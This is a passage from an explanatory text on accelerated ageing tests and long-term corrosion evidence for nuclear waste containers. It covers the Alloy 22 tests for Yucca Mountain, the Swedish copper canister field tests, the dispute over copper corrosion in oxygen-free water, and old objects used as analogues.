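Some cable plastics partly melt between about 80 and 120 °C. Below that range, molecules connecting tiny crystals hold the material together, and oxidation weakens it by cutting these molecules. Above that range, the crystals have melted, and melted polymers are less sensitive to ageing. A test at 130 °C may therefore not show how the solid plastic becomes brittle.

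Running a machine faster can have a similar effect. Escobar and Meeker report that certain copying-machine parts tend to last more copies when the machine prints faster. Engineers who count copies in a fast test would overestimate how many copies the parts would last in an ordinary office.

Damage can also peak in the middle of a range, as in the earlier example of metal that corrodes fastest just before it dries. Porter's *Wrong Method* describes valves that failed at one temperature but worked well at any higher or lower one. Tests at one or two fixed temperatures would probably have missed the fault. Porter recommends varying all the stresses at random and applying them together, which increases the chance of finding a combination that causes failure. This method does not give a lifetime, because engineers then have no simple way to convert time in the test to time in service.

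### Checking an accelerated test

Testing at several stress levels lets engineers estimate E or n instead of assuming it, and may reveal a change of mechanism. One American cable standard specifies at least three temperatures, 10 °C or more apart, with a life of over 5,000 hours at the lowest. The Sandia team compared the full ageing curves at each temperature. If heat only speeds up ageing, multiplying the times at each temperature by a suitable constant should make the curves coincide. Curves with different shapes indicate that something else has changed.

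Data from an accelerated test may fit two formulas that give different predictions for normal use. In a test of metal springs, analysts estimated how many cycles would pass before 10 per cent of the springs failed in normal use. The estimate was 900 million if life depended on the logarithm of the spring's movement, but 84 million if it depended on the movement itself. The measurements favoured the logarithm but did not rule out the other formula. Escobar and Meeker suggest that designers could use the lower figure to be cautious, although engineers with experience of similar springs thought the logarithm was probably right.

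A similar calculation can show how wrong E would have to be before a part became unsafe. Sandia researchers aged one cable insulation for 11 years at 99 °C without reaching the end of its practical life. With an E of 0.79 eV, this implied a life of about 470 years at 50 °C. The life would fall below 60 years only if the average E between those temperatures were about 0.34 eV or lower. This is strong evidence because such a large drop in E would be surprising, and because the test was long enough that a 50-year life required an acceleration factor below 10.

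Inspecting the damage can reveal problems that cannot be seen from failure times alone. Gillen's *A critical assessment of the Arrhenius oven-aging methodology* found that the Arrhenius formula closely fitted how far a nitrile rubber stretched before breaking. But stiffness measurements across the samples showed that they had aged unevenly from the start at 125 °C. The good fit was partly accidental, because cracks began at the hardened surface and quickly spread through the sample, so the stretch at breaking depended mainly on the surface, where oxygen was plentiful. The force needed to break the rubber depended on the whole thickness and did not fit the formula. Jacobson and Celina recommend cutting open samples after any test between 90 and 140 °C to compare the surface with the inside.

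Inspection could also have revealed fault B in the invented device. If damage from fault B builds up steadily, a device that fails from fault A at 90 °C is a tenth of the way to failing from fault B. An engineer who looks for changes beyond the broken part might find this damage and measure how fast it grows at different temperatures.

The most direct check is a confirmation test near service conditions. Few specimens will fail, so the test has to detect small changes in them. In the test of the electronic device, engineers also kept 30 units at their normal operating temperature of 10 °C, and none failed. This shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 10 per cent of such units would fail within the test period, and it is little evidence about later years.

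For a slow process, researchers can learn more from a confirmation test by measuring small amounts of damage, as the Sandia team did with its oxygen measurements, or by running the test longer. For example, researchers kept samples of Alloy 22, the nickel alloy chosen for the outer shell of Yucca Mountain's containers, in warm salt solutions for years.

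## Corrosion tests that run for years in the laboratory

The Alloy 22 samples were at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where the tests began in late 1996. According to *The Long-Term Corrosion Test Facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, 22 vessels each contained about 1,000 litres of concentrated brine at 60 or 90 °C. They held more than 7,000 specimens of metals ranging from carbon steel to titanium and Alloy 22. Many were flat coupons that researchers could weigh to measure corrosion. Others were bent into a U to test whether the metal would crack under tension. Researchers took out thousands of specimens in August and September 2006, so even the longest exposure lasted less than ten years.

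The Alloy 22 shell of each container was to be 20 millimetres thick. A film of chromium oxide forms on the alloy and slows its corrosion. Sagüés and Di Bella (2001), in *Proceedings From an International Workshop on Long-Term Passive Behavior*, point out that the whole shell depends on this film, which is only nanometres thick. The alloy is therefore a real counterpart to the invented metal whose film failed in year 5,000. By 2003 industry had used Alloy 22 for only about 25 years.

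### Weighing a loss of a few nanometres

Researchers weigh a coupon, immerse it, clean off any deposits and weigh it again. If it has lost a mass ΔW, the average corrosion rate is

rate = ΔW ÷ (ρ × A × t),

where ρ is the density of the metal, A is the surface area of the coupon and t is the time in the brine.

Enos and Bryan (2012), in *Immersion Tests to Evaluate Corrosion of Alloy 22 in Heated Brine Solutions*, used this method when they repeated some of the Livermore tests. Many of their coupons weighed about 30 grams and had a surface area of about 28.5 square centimetres. They could measure a change in weight to about 30 micrograms, a millionth of the coupon's weight. Spread over the whole surface, 30 micrograms is a layer 1.2 nanometres (nm) deep. An error of that size changes the calculated corrosion rate by 4.8 nm a year in a three-month test, but by only 0.6 nm a year in a two-year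 test. The results varied between coupons by more than this error, and Enos and Bryan put their detection limit at about 2 nm a year.

Wong, Lian and colleagues found no corrosion rate above 23 nm a year in the original tests (*Surface Analysis of Alloy 22 Coupons Exposed for Five Years*, 2003). At an illustrative 10 nm a year, a 20-millimetre wall would last two million years. A five-year test would remove only 50 nm, or about 250 layers of atoms. Engineers would have to predict the corrosion of the rest of the wall after observing the loss of one part in 400,000.

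Corrosion usually slows as the film matures. *Corrosion Rate of Alloy 22 as a Function of Immersion Time* reports this pattern, with rates below 50 nm a year after more than 100 days in concentrated brines at 100 °C. Applying a five-year rate to later years therefore overestimates corrosion, which is conservative, provided that the film survives.

### From coupons to containers

The US Department of Energy's lifetime model divided the surface of each container into about 1,400 patches, each about the size of a test coupon, according to the *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction*. The model assigned each patch a corrosion rate drawn at random from a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that analysts had fitted to the measured rates. It then calculated when the first patch would corrode through and how the open area would grow. The patches that were still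 intact continued to limit how much water entered and how much radioactive material left.

The first hole appears in the patch that corrodes fastest, so its timing depends on the upper tail of the distribution of corrosion rates. In a Weibull distribution, the chance that a patch corrodes faster than r is exp[−(r/s)ᵇ], where s sets the scale and b the shape. Suppose b is 1 and s is 10 nm a year, which makes the average rate 10 nm a year. With 1,400 independent patches, there is an even chance that the fastest exceeds 76 nm a year. At that rate, a patch would penetrate the wall in about 260,000 years, compared with two million at the average rate.

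Only about one patch in 2,000 would corrode that fast. Researchers would have to test about 2,000 coupons to expect to see one such rate, so in practice they estimate it from a fitted curve. The predicted time of the first hole therefore depends partly on which formula they choose for the curve, even if the average rate is well known.

Many of the department's choices made corrosion look worse. Sproat (2007), writing as director of the department's waste office, defended several of the choices listed in the table.

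| Choice in the model | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|
| Using crevice coupons with unpolished backs to set the rates | Safe, because the rough backs raise the measured loss |
| Taking most data from samples with welds | Probably safe, because only a small part of a container has welds |
| Applying uniform corrosion for the whole life of the repository, at up to about 10 micrometres a year at 200 °C | Safe for periods when the surface is dry |
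| Assuming that localised corrosion, once dripping water has started it, runs very fast until it penetrates the wall | Safe |
| Making the rate of uniform corrosion depend on temperature but not on the chemistry of the water | Unknown without tests in every relevant water |
| Leaving out localised corrosion caused by brine in dust | Non-conservative if such corrosion occurs |

### Objections to the test conditions

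In September 2000 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2000) told the department that its model of uniform corrosion relied almost entirely on the Livermore data. The brines in those tests imitated evaporated water from a nearby well. Two of the main brines were 1,000 times as concentrated as the well water, but the board still considered the test brines dilute compared with what might form on a hot container. Other work at Livermore had shown that concentrated brines could exist at up to 120 °C, but the long tests went no higher than 90 °C. The board also questioned whether the well water was similar enough to the water in the rock around the containers.

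Hotter tests in stronger brines could have answered these objections. The board's concern about the film was harder to answer, because the board listed several ways the film might deteriorate slowly. Microscopic defects could accumulate in the film as it moves into the metal, or corrosion products could build up and affect it. The electrical potential of the metal might also rise slowly until the film began to dissolve, and the alloy's high molybdenum content could encourage this. A five-year test might end before any of these processes had a visible effect.

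The board asked for a better understanding of what preserves or dissolves the film. It also wanted examples of similar films that had survived for archaeological or geological periods in aggressive surroundings. In 2001 it held the workshop whose proceedings Sagüés and Di Bella edited. The department had an outside group, the Waste Package Materials Performance Peer Review Panel (2002), review the evidence and the department's planned experiments.

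### Brine from salty dust

A container can get wet even when it is hotter than the boiling point of water, because some salts absorb water vapour from the air and dissolve in it. This process is called deliquescence. Dust containing such salts would settle on the containers while fans ventilated the tunnels, possibly for 50 years or more.

In November 2003 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2003) concluded that the resulting brine would probably cause crevice corrosion, a rapid attack inside narrow gaps. The department expected the containers to peak at 160 to 180 °C and to stay above boiling for about 1,000 years. In its own experiments, calcium chloride brine attacked crevices in Alloy 22 at about 140 °C and perhaps below 120 °C. Such brine could exist at up to about 160 °C, so a cooling container would spend 100 to 200 years or more in the dangerous range. The board expected the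 attack to continue after the container cooled and eventually to perforate it, but considered perforation unlikely if the containers never exceeded 95 °C.

Margaret Chu, who then directed the department's waste office, had rejected an earlier letter from the board. She denied that the data supported "such definitive conclusions", according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca project director Chu disputes corrosion*. The department argued that nitrate in the dust would inhibit corrosion and that the brine would not last. In an experiment at 150 °C, calcium chloride brine had given off acid gas and turned into a harmless solid within about 20 hours.

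The board replied that the samples in that experiment had no crevices and that a stream of gas had swept the acid away. Acid might escape much more slowly from a narrow gap on a container. The department's data also suggested that nitrate might not protect the metal above 140 °C.

The department had calculated an upper limit on the damage as well. If all the available chloride attacked the containers evenly, it would remove a layer less than 1 millimetre thick. As with the oxygen trapped around a copper canister, this limited how much metal would be lost but not where. Removing a 1-millimetre layer from a 20-millimetre wall takes away as much metal as making holes through 5 per cent of the wall's area. The board concluded that the same amount of chloride could perforate almost all the containers.

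Eight months later the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2004) reversed its conclusion about calcium chloride. New chemical evidence indicated that the dust would contain little of it and that significant amounts would not form on the containers. The department's contractors had spent several years testing the alloy in hot, chloride-rich brines. The tests had revealed a real weakness, but in a brine the alloy was unlikely to be exposed to, and the board now considered them of limited relevance. The board said this showed the need for close cooperation between specialists in fields such as corrosion and geochemistry.

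*Long-Term Corrosion Behavior of Alloy 22 in 5 M CaCl2 at 120°C* reports that crevice corrosion began but, even in that brine, had not grown significantly after more than a year. This is some evidence against rapid perforation, although a year is short compared with the centuries a container would take to cool.

### The dispute over nitrate brines

The department then found that mixtures of sodium and potassium salts, which the dust would probably contain, could form brines at 200 °C or more. The board held a workshop on these brines in September 2006. Participants considered five questions in turn: whether the brines can form, whether they last, whether they are corrosive, whether they start localised corrosion, and whether that corrosion would penetrate the wall. A "no" to any of these would justify leaving the process out of the model. According to the board's letter on the workshop, Garrick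 (2007), most participants agreed that the brines could form but did not agree on the other four questions.

Two sets of experiments seemed to contradict each other. In sealed vessels, localised corrosion occurred at 160 and 220 °C, even with 7.4 nitrate ions for every chloride ion. In vessels that let acid gases escape, researchers saw no localised corrosion at 150 to 180 °C, but they measured uniform corrosion rates of about 1 micrometre a year, with some as high as 10. These rates are 100 to 1,000 times the illustrative rate of 10 nanometres a year. The escape of gas probably explains why the type of corrosion differed, but nobody knew how freely gas would escape from the dust on a container.

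The Electric Power Research Institute argued that any localised attack would slow down as it deepened. If chemicals have to diffuse into a growing crevice, the depth increases with the square root of time. On that basis, the institute estimated that the deepest attack would reach about 5 millimetres after 200 years. If the same process continued, the attack would reach 20 millimetres after 3,200 years, because four times the depth takes 16 times as long. But experiments suggested that depth grew with only about the 0.1 power of time, which would keep it below 1 millimetre after 2,000 years.

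In his letter, Garrick called the use of laboratory tests to rule out localised corrosion "highly questionable". Crevice corrosion seldom stops by itself in industry, and test results depend heavily on how researchers make the crevice. When they pressed a plastic instead of a ceramic against the metal, the attack changed greatly. Garrick listed other evidence that might rule out localised corrosion, such as proof that nitrate moves into a crevice faster than chloride and so protects the metal there.

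Sproat replied that the department had no clear evidence for that mechanism and did not rely on it. Its main argument was that dust contains very little salt. The department estimated at most 1.8 microlitres of brine on each square centimetre, a layer 18 micrometres thick. Water dripping from the rock could bring fresh salt for centuries, so the department did include localised corrosion from dripping water in its model.

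A rough calculation shows why the small amount of brine matters. If the brine contains 10 moles of chloride per litre and each atom of dissolved metal permanently binds two chloride ions, the brine on one square centimetre could dissolve a layer of metal only about 0.6 micrometres deep. To make a hole of one square millimetre through the wall, all the chloride from about 300 square centimetres of surface would have to move to that spot. The dust would probably prevent this by holding much of the brine in place.

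But the chloride may not stay bound. Dissolved metal reacts with water to form acid, which can free the chloride to attack more metal. The department argued that corrosion products would trap the chloride. This argument made extensive damage from dust look unlikely, but without evidence that the trapping was permanent, the amount of salt did not set a strict upper limit on how deep the corrosion could go.

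### The licence application and the repeated tests

Bechtel SAIC Company, the department's contractor, had recommended leaving corrosion by dust brines out of the licence-application model. Garrick was puzzled that the department included localised corrosion from dripping water but not from dust, and suggested that including both would make the assessment more credible. Sproat maintained that the existing evidence was adequate.

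The department submitted its application in 2008, but the programme stopped before the container model had received a full review. NRC staff later completed a safety evaluation and accepted the department's case for the period after closure. But the formal hearing, where opponents could have challenged the corrosion model, stopped in 2011 without a decision.

Meanwhile, researchers had found errors in how the Livermore samples were prepared and organic contamination in the brines. Enos and Bryan therefore repolished some of the original coupons, so that the metal would be the same, and put them in fresh solutions for up to two years. Two of the solutions followed Livermore recipes, one acidic (pH 2.7) and one alkaline (about pH 10), and the third was a plain salt solution.

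| Solution | Room temperature | 60 °C | 90 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidic brine | Below detection | 46 nm a year | 457 nm a year |
| Alkaline brine | Below detection | Below detection | No usable result |
| Salt solution | Below detection | Below detection | Below detection |

Enos and Bryan found that the acidic brine was far more corrosive than the alkaline brine, and that heat made the corrosion much worse. In the original tests, the alkaline brine had appeared to be the most corrosive, and the results at 60 and 90 °C had looked the same. The finding about acid agrees with the chemistry of chromium, whose protective oxide is unstable in strong acid. At 90 °C the acidic brine removed metal about 20 times as fast as the highest rate in the five-year results.

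At 457 nm a year, corrosion would penetrate the 20-millimetre wall in about 44,000 years, compared with 870,000 years at 23 nm a year. A container would not stay at 90 °C for that long, and it might never be exposed to such acidic water. For the alkaline brine, the old measurements were probably too high, at least at 60 °C. The Livermore results were therefore conservative for only one of the two brines, and a model that used the same corrosion rate regardless of water chemistry could not reflect this difference. Running the original tests for longer would not have removed the contamination.

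Enos and Bryan also looked for one possible cause of late failure. Some scientists had suggested that sulphur from the alloy might gradually collect beneath the oxide film and destroy it, and more sulphur should collect as more metal dissolves. At 90 °C the acidic brine dissolved about 900 nm of metal in two years, which would take about 90 years at an illustrative rate of 10 nm a year. Enos and Bryan found no build-up of sulphur beneath the film. This is better evidence against that mechanism than two more years in a mild brine would have been, but it does not cover the much larger loss of metal over thousands of years or the other mechanisms on the board's list.

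Most other countries have since moved away from alloys that depend on a protective film. The *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction* attributes the shift partly to criticism of early attempts to predict localised corrosion. Waste organisations now generally prefer copper or carbon steel, which corrode more evenly, and they make the wall thick enough to allow for the metal lost.

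### Waste glass that starts to dissolve faster again

The test in alkaline brine at 90 °C gave no usable result because the brine dissolved some of its glass flask. Silica from the flask formed a crust on the coupons, mostly of mordenite, a zeolite mineral. Zeolites can also make nuclear waste glass dissolve faster after years of slow dissolution.

Several countries mix the liquid waste from reprocessing spent fuel into molten borosilicate glass, which hardens inside steel canisters. If groundwater reaches the glass, it dissolves in up to three stages:

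1. In fresh water, the glass dissolves quickly.
2. Silica builds up in the water and a porous gel forms on the glass. Together they slow dissolution, often by a factor of 1,000 or more.
3. In some tests, dissolution speeds up again, after a delay that may last weeks or years.

The usual explanation for the third stage is that zeolite crystals form. The crystals take silicon and aluminium from the water and the gel. This makes the gel less protective, and the glass dissolves faster, replacing what they removed. Hot, strongly alkaline water favours these crystals, and dissolving glass can make the water more alkaline by releasing sodium. The composition of the glass also matters. French researchers kept their country's reference waste glass in hot water with granite for more than 25 years, and it remained in the slow stage.

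A restart could greatly shorten the time the glass lasts. Suppose, in round numbers, that water has to dissolve 5 millimetres of glass from each side of a cracked piece. This takes 50 years at 100 micrometres a year and 500,000 years at 10 nanometres a year. If the slow stage ended after 1,000 years and the rate rose to 10 micrometres a year, the piece would be gone about 500 years later.

Lifetime models often use the fast initial rate until the water is rich in silica, and a much lower rate after that. Modellers can leave out the third stage if they show that the repository will be too cool or not alkaline enough for the crystals to form. Some add a faster stage as a separate case. They could also assume the initial rate throughout, which is usually an upper bound because glass in the third stage has generally dissolved more slowly than fresh glass, but that would lose nearly all the benefit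 of the slow stage.

Researchers no longer have to wait for the first crystals to form. In experiments published in 2017, a French team seeded the water with zeolite crystals, which shortened or eliminated the delay before the restart. American researchers then used seeds with a range of glasses at temperatures from 22 to 90 °C. Some glasses sped up almost at once, some after a delay, and others did not speed up during the test. Seeding tests directly for the way the prediction might fail, as scraping the film off a metal does. Researchers can use it to identify vulnerable glasses and measure how fast they dissolve after a restart, but not to determine how long crystals would take to form by themselves in a repository.

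Long exposures without seeds are still useful for measuring the slow rate and ruling out early failure in the waters tested. Extending a test from five years to ten halves the effect of a fixed weighing error on the measured rate. But it only increases the test's coverage of a 10,000-year life from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, and it could not detect a film failure or a restart in year 5,000.

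## Retrieved underground experiments and very old objects

Laboratory tests leave out much of what surrounds a buried canister, such as the rock, the local microbes and clay that takes years to soak up water. So researchers have buried copper and steel in underground laboratories, dug them up years later and measured the damage. For periods longer than a few decades, they study analogues, which are old objects or natural materials that have spent centuries or more in the ground.

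### Copper buried for up to 20 years

In the late 1990s SKB buried seven heated copper pipes in bentonite about 450 metres underground at its Äspö laboratory in Sweden. SKB designed the experiment, called the Long-Term Test of Buffer Material (LOT), to study the clay, but also placed four weighed copper coupons around each pipe. Two of the packages, S2 and A3, stayed in the ground for 20 years.

The pipes were too large to weigh, so Johansson, Svensson and colleagues (2020), in *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests*, estimated corrosion from the amount of copper that had moved into the clay. They compared this estimate with an oxygen balance like the one SKB uses for canisters. Air in the clay, sand and gaps initially held about 0.65 moles of oxygen, enough to remove an average of 13.2 µm from the pipe.

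SKB's Prototype Repository, also at Äspö, contained six full-size canisters with electric heaters, and SKB dug up two of them in 2011. In the FEBEX experiment at the Grimsel laboratory in Switzerland, Spanish and Swiss researchers buried steel heaters in a bentonite-filled tunnel, with copper coupons nearby. *Corrosion of copper in repository-like field tests* (Johansson, 2019) compared these and other tests with SKB's corrosion model.

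| Test | Time buried | Temperature | Copper lost | Loss if all the trapped oxygen attacked the copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT S2 | 20 years | Up to 90 °C | About 1.5 µm on average, 4.8 µm at the worst place measured | 13.2 µm on average |
| LOT A3 | 20 years | Up to about 120 °C | About 5 µm on average, 13.8 µm at the worst place measured | 13.2 µm on average |
| Prototype | 7 to 8 years | 35 °C at the electrode | 2.8 to 5.6 µm, estimated from an electrode above a canister | About 45 µm on average |
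| FEBEX | 18 years | About 100 °C | 8.5 µm | No firm figure, because steel competed for the oxygen and air may have leaked in |

The 45 µm figure for the Prototype is calculated by assuming that the 28 moles of oxygen in the canister's own hole corrode the canister's 17.7 square metres of copper evenly. Oxygen in the tunnel above could in principle add another 700 µm.

The average loss in both LOT packages was below the limit. The hottest part of the A3 pipe lost slightly more than 13.2 µm, but the balance limits only the total loss. The coldest quarter of the pipe lost less than 1 µm.

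The comparison is imprecise because nobody knows exactly how much oxygen was present. Seven tubes stood open to the tunnel for four months and may have let in more oxygen. But if groundwater had filled the outer gaps and the sand at the start, the remaining oxygen could have removed only 4.3 µm, less than the A3 pipe lost. Johansson and colleagues consider even this discrepancy consistent with corrosion by oxygen, given the open tubes and measurement errors. With such a wide range of possible predictions, the test could have exposed only a large error in the model.

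LOT gives better evidence that corrosion slows down. The hottest part of a pipe retrieved after six years had lost 9.6 µm. At that rate it would have lost 32 µm in 20 years, but A3, which was buried that long, lost 13.8 µm. The coupons lost 3.7 to 4.8 µm in packages retrieved after a year or two, 1.5 to 2.5 µm after six years and 0.6 to 1.3 µm after 20. Corrosion cannot reverse, so the packages must have differed in other ways, such as how much oxygen reached the copper and how quickly the clay became wet.

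Johansson found that copper corroded more in tests with more trapped oxygen, as SKB's model predicts. But the tests with the most oxygen were generally also hotter and longer, and 13 coupons are too few to separate these effects reliably.

Uneven corrosion is harder to judge. The deepest pit on the LOT coupons measured 57 µm, but SKB had not examined their surfaces before burying them, and newly machined copper can have defects just as deep. One FEBEX coupon had a pit about 100 µm deep, more than ten times the average loss from the coupon beside it. This pit is deeper than the 50 µm that SKB adds to the average corrosion depth to allow for roughness, although it is not clear that corrosion made it. A newer statistical model allows for rare pits of up to about 1 millimetre, only a fiftieth of the wall's thickness.

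Diomidis and King report in *The corrosion of radioactive waste disposal canisters based on in situ tests* that the steel heaters in the FEBEX experiment corroded only slightly and evenly, because their heat had kept the surrounding clay dry. Metal sensors that extended towards the cooler, wetter rock had pits and cracks. These results are hard to apply to a sealed repository because the supply of oxygen in the experiment is uncertain.

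Another Swiss experiment suggests that the oxygen balance is more conservative than its designers knew. At the Mont Terri laboratory, researchers filled a 50-metre tunnel with bentonite, and the trapped oxygen largely disappeared within weeks. The steel heaters were still too dry to corrode, so something else had consumed it, perhaps the tunnel supports, microbes or the clay. In a repository, the same processes could remove oxygen before it reached the canisters.

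### Why the tests cannot check the later phase

SKB's model predicts that sulphide will corrode the copper very slowly once the oxygen has gone. The highest figure given earlier for intact clay was 0.045 millimetres in 100,000 years, or 9 nanometres in 20 years. Corrosion depths on the LOT coupons differed by up to 700 nanometres, so sulphide could have corroded them ten times faster than predicted and weighing them would not have shown it.

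The chemistry of the copper surfaces confirms that these tests ended early in the process. Most of the corrosion products in LOT contained oxygen, with small amounts of copper sulphide. Electrical measurements in the Prototype showed that its oxygen was gone after seven years, but sulphide from the groundwater had not yet replaced it as the main cause of corrosion. Diomidis and King point out that larger experiments are more likely to represent only the early phase.

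A smaller test at Äspö, called MiniCan, used up its oxygen within months because its miniature canisters were at about 15 °C and had at most three centimetres of dense clay around them. In the package with dense clay, copper lost only 0.2 µm in eight and a half years, and its surface contained about as much sulphur as oxygen.

That average rate would remove 2 millimetres in 100,000 years, more than 40 times the highest prediction for intact clay. This does not confirm the much lower predicted rate, but it does not refute the model either, because oxygen caused part of the loss and the clay was less than a tenth as thick as in a repository.

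Sulphide-producing bacteria flourished in a MiniCan package with loose clay, and within five years its cast-iron coupons had corroded away completely. They had lost at least 500 µm a year, while a copper coupon in the same package lost only 0.15 µm a year. When SKB designed the test in 2005, its engineers did not fully appreciate that dense clay suppresses these bacteria. They learned this from the test by accident, and the safety of the canister now depends partly on the clay staying dense.

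### Does copper corrode in oxygen-free water?

SKB's model assumes that water by itself does not corrode copper to any important extent. The reaction would have to release hydrogen:

2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

According to standard thermodynamic data, this reaction stops at room temperature when the hydrogen pressure reaches about 10⁻¹⁶ bar, which happens almost immediately. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, reported that copper in pure, oxygen-free water produced measurable hydrogen. If he was right, the model had left out a corrosive substance, the water itself, which would never run out. Stephan-Scherb and Panjiyar (2025), in *Trust in corrosion analysis for canister materials*, trace a continuing scientific debate to Hultquist's paper.

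Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and colleagues later reported that the reaction in warm water continued until the hydrogen pressure reached about a thousandth of a bar. They also described copper kept in flasks of water for 15 years. The copper corroded much more in a flask sealed with palladium, which hydrogen can pass through, than in one sealed with platinum, which it cannot. They suggested that the reaction formed an unfamiliar compound containing hydrogen, to which the standard data for copper oxide would not apply.

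Within three years, two groups tried to repeat the 1986 result and did not find the hydrogen. Theoretical work published in 2012 found that a solid copper hydroxide can exist but is less stable than ordinary copper oxide. SKB also paid for experiments at Uppsala University with extremely pure copper and water, and these gave no sign of continuing corrosion. Hultquist and colleagues nevertheless published further measurements of hydrogen in 2015.

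A joint Swiss, Canadian and Belgian programme has since measured the hydrogen. Nagra's *Nuclear Waste Consortium Research Programme on Corrosion and Gas Generation* describes a method that can detect corrosion as slow as 0.01 nanometres a year, less than one layer of atoms. In near-neutral water at 75 °C, copper always corroded at well below 1 nanometre a year, and over several years the rate often fell too low to detect. Adding chloride or a little sulphide raised the rate briefly, to 0.4 nanometres a year at most.

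At 1 nanometre a year, a canister would lose 0.1 millimetres in 100,000 years. Waste organisations sponsored this work, but it tested the disputed claim directly by looking for the hydrogen that the reaction must release. It is strong evidence that any such corrosion is too slow to matter. It does not cover pitting or cracking, because the method measures only the average corrosion over the whole surface.

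According to the *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction*, SKB also considered what would happen if the critics were right. Its 2011 assessment included corrosion by oxygen-free water as a "what-if" case, which analysts use to check whether the repository would still be safe if something they consider unlikely or impossible happened.

A rough calculation shows why the disputed reaction could still be slow. It can continue only as fast as hydrogen escapes through the clay, so the formula used earlier for sulphide, D × c ÷ L, also applies. At a hydrogen pressure of a thousandth of a bar, water next to the copper holds about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ moles of hydrogen per cubic centimetre. If D is 10⁻⁶ square centimetres per second and the clay is 35 centimetres thick, the flux is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ moles per square centimetre per second. The reaction consumes two copper atoms for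 each hydrogen molecule it produces, so the canister would lose about 0.01 millimetres in 100,000 years.

If erosion of the clay let hydrogen escape 100 times faster, the loss would be 1 millimetre. The calculation uses the critics' own figure for the pressure, so it is a good answer to the claim about general corrosion, but it does not address their related concern that hydrogen could enter the copper and make it brittle.

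### From the court's objections to the government's decision

*Quality assurance review of SKB's copper corrosion experiments* (2010), published by Sweden's radiation regulator, SSM, examined LOT and MiniCan partly because independent researchers had questioned SKB's account of oxygen-free corrosion.

In January 2018 the regulator and the Land and Environment Court gave the government conflicting advice on the repository. The regulator recommended approval. The court found the evidence on the canister insufficient and wanted more on five subjects:

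- corrosion by oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- stress corrosion cracking caused by sulphide
- embrittlement by hydrogen
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement

For pitting and cracking, it also asked about the "sauna effect", in which water evaporates near the hot canister and leaves salt behind.

SKB submitted more evidence in 2019, and in September the regulator told the government that SKB had answered the questions satisfactorily. The regulator agreed with the court that the canister was very important, but it judged the canister, clay and rock together and concluded that the repository would meet the risk limit by a large margin.

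That autumn SKB dug up LOT S2 and A3, which it had originally planned to retrieve after five years. *Input to the SSM quality assurance review of the SKB LOT project* (2020), by the environmental group MKG, describes a meeting at which MKG and two KTH researchers raised criticisms with the regulator. Lindén (2021), writing for another environmental group, Milkas, objected that SKB had not designed LOT to study copper corrosion and had not characterised the coupons beforehand. SKB's researchers acknowledge both limitations.

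Critics also suggested that water itself might have caused the corrosion in LOT. Johansson and colleagues replied that LOT cannot test this idea, because the trapped oxygen was enough to explain the corrosion they measured. That is a fair answer, but it also means SKB cannot use LOT to refute the critics.

LOT can still give a rough upper limit on steady corrosion, by assuming that oxygen caused none of the damage and that water corroded the copper at a constant rate for 20 years. The most corroded coupon in the two packages lost 1.3 µm, which would be 6.5 millimetres in 100,000 years. The hottest part of the S2 pipe, at up to 90 °C, would lose 24 millimetres in that time.

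Both are less than the wall's 50-millimetre thickness. The hottest part of A3 gives 69 millimetres, enough to penetrate the wall, but SKB's design keeps canisters below 100 °C, and they will cool over thousands of years.

The regulator published its assessment in March 2021. Strömberg, Egan and colleagues (2021), in *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat från försökspaketen A3*, judged the LOT results reliable and in line with established knowledge of the period just after closure. They also stated that LOT added no explicit new information on the court's five subjects. Cromnier (2021), in *Granskning av LOT-försök*, records that the regulator sent the review to the environment ministry on 11 March, at the ministry's request.

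The Swedish government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, and the court granted an environmental permit with conditions in October 2024. SKB began work at Forsmark in January 2025 and expects construction to take about ten years. Finland's project is further ahead.

These decisions settled whether the projects could go ahead but did not establish whether Hultquist's measurements were correct. The *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction* dismisses corrosion in oxygen-free water as a "laboratory curiosity" with no safety significance, though some of its authors work for waste organisations. The hydrogen measurements support that judgement for general corrosion. But SKB could not have known this in 1986, and the dispute led to much better evidence for an assumption that SKB's model depended on.

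### Copper, iron and glass that have already lasted

Analogues are the only physical evidence that covers periods as long as those in a safety assessment. Some of the best known involve native copper (copper that occurs naturally as a metal), which has survived in rock on Michigan's Keweenaw Peninsula for about a billion years.

| Analogue | Age | What researchers found | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
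| Thin sheets of native copper in mudstone in Devon, England | More than 170 million years | 30 to 80 per cent of the original thickness remains | Copper can survive in compacted clay for geological periods |
| Bronze cannon from the warship *Kronan*, which sank in the Baltic in 1676 | About 310 years when studied | An average loss of about 0.15 µm a year | A canister would lose 15 mm in 100,000 years at that rate |
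| Roughly 875,000 iron nails that Roman soldiers buried at Inchtuthil, Scotland | Almost 1,900 years when found | The outer nails had rusted into a crust, but many inner ones were in good condition | The outer iron used up oxygen and protected the rest |
| Roman glass from a shipwreck near the French island of Embiez | About 1,800 years | The glass had altered along its cracks, especially those open to the sea | A model based on laboratory tests can reproduce the alteration |
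| Volcanic glass of basalt composition | Up to millions of years | Fresh glass remains beneath altered layers | Glass can dissolve slowly for very long periods |

The cannon supports the broad claim that thick copper can last a long time in clay. At the cannon's rate, corrosion would take more than 300,000 years to penetrate 50 millimetres. The cannon does not confirm SKB's predicted rate for sulphide corrosion, which is hundreds of times lower.

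### What corroded away is not there to be found

Researchers can examine only the objects that survived. Suppose that a sheet of metal with thickness d corrodes from both sides. It will have disappeared after time t unless its average corrosion rate is less than

d ÷ 2t.

For a sheet 2 millimetres thick and 170 million years old, the limit on the corrosion rate is 0.006 nanometres a year. Any such sheet that a geologist finds must have corroded more slowly than this, whether nine in ten of the original sheets survived or only one in a million.

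Evidence from very old objects is subject to survivorship bias. The Devon copper sheets show that copper can last a very long time in some conditions, but not that most copper in clay will. To estimate the chance of survival, researchers would also have to count the sheets that disappeared, perhaps by looking for the stains or hollows they left in the rock. This is easier with volcanic glass, because it often leaves clay and zeolites behind when it alters.

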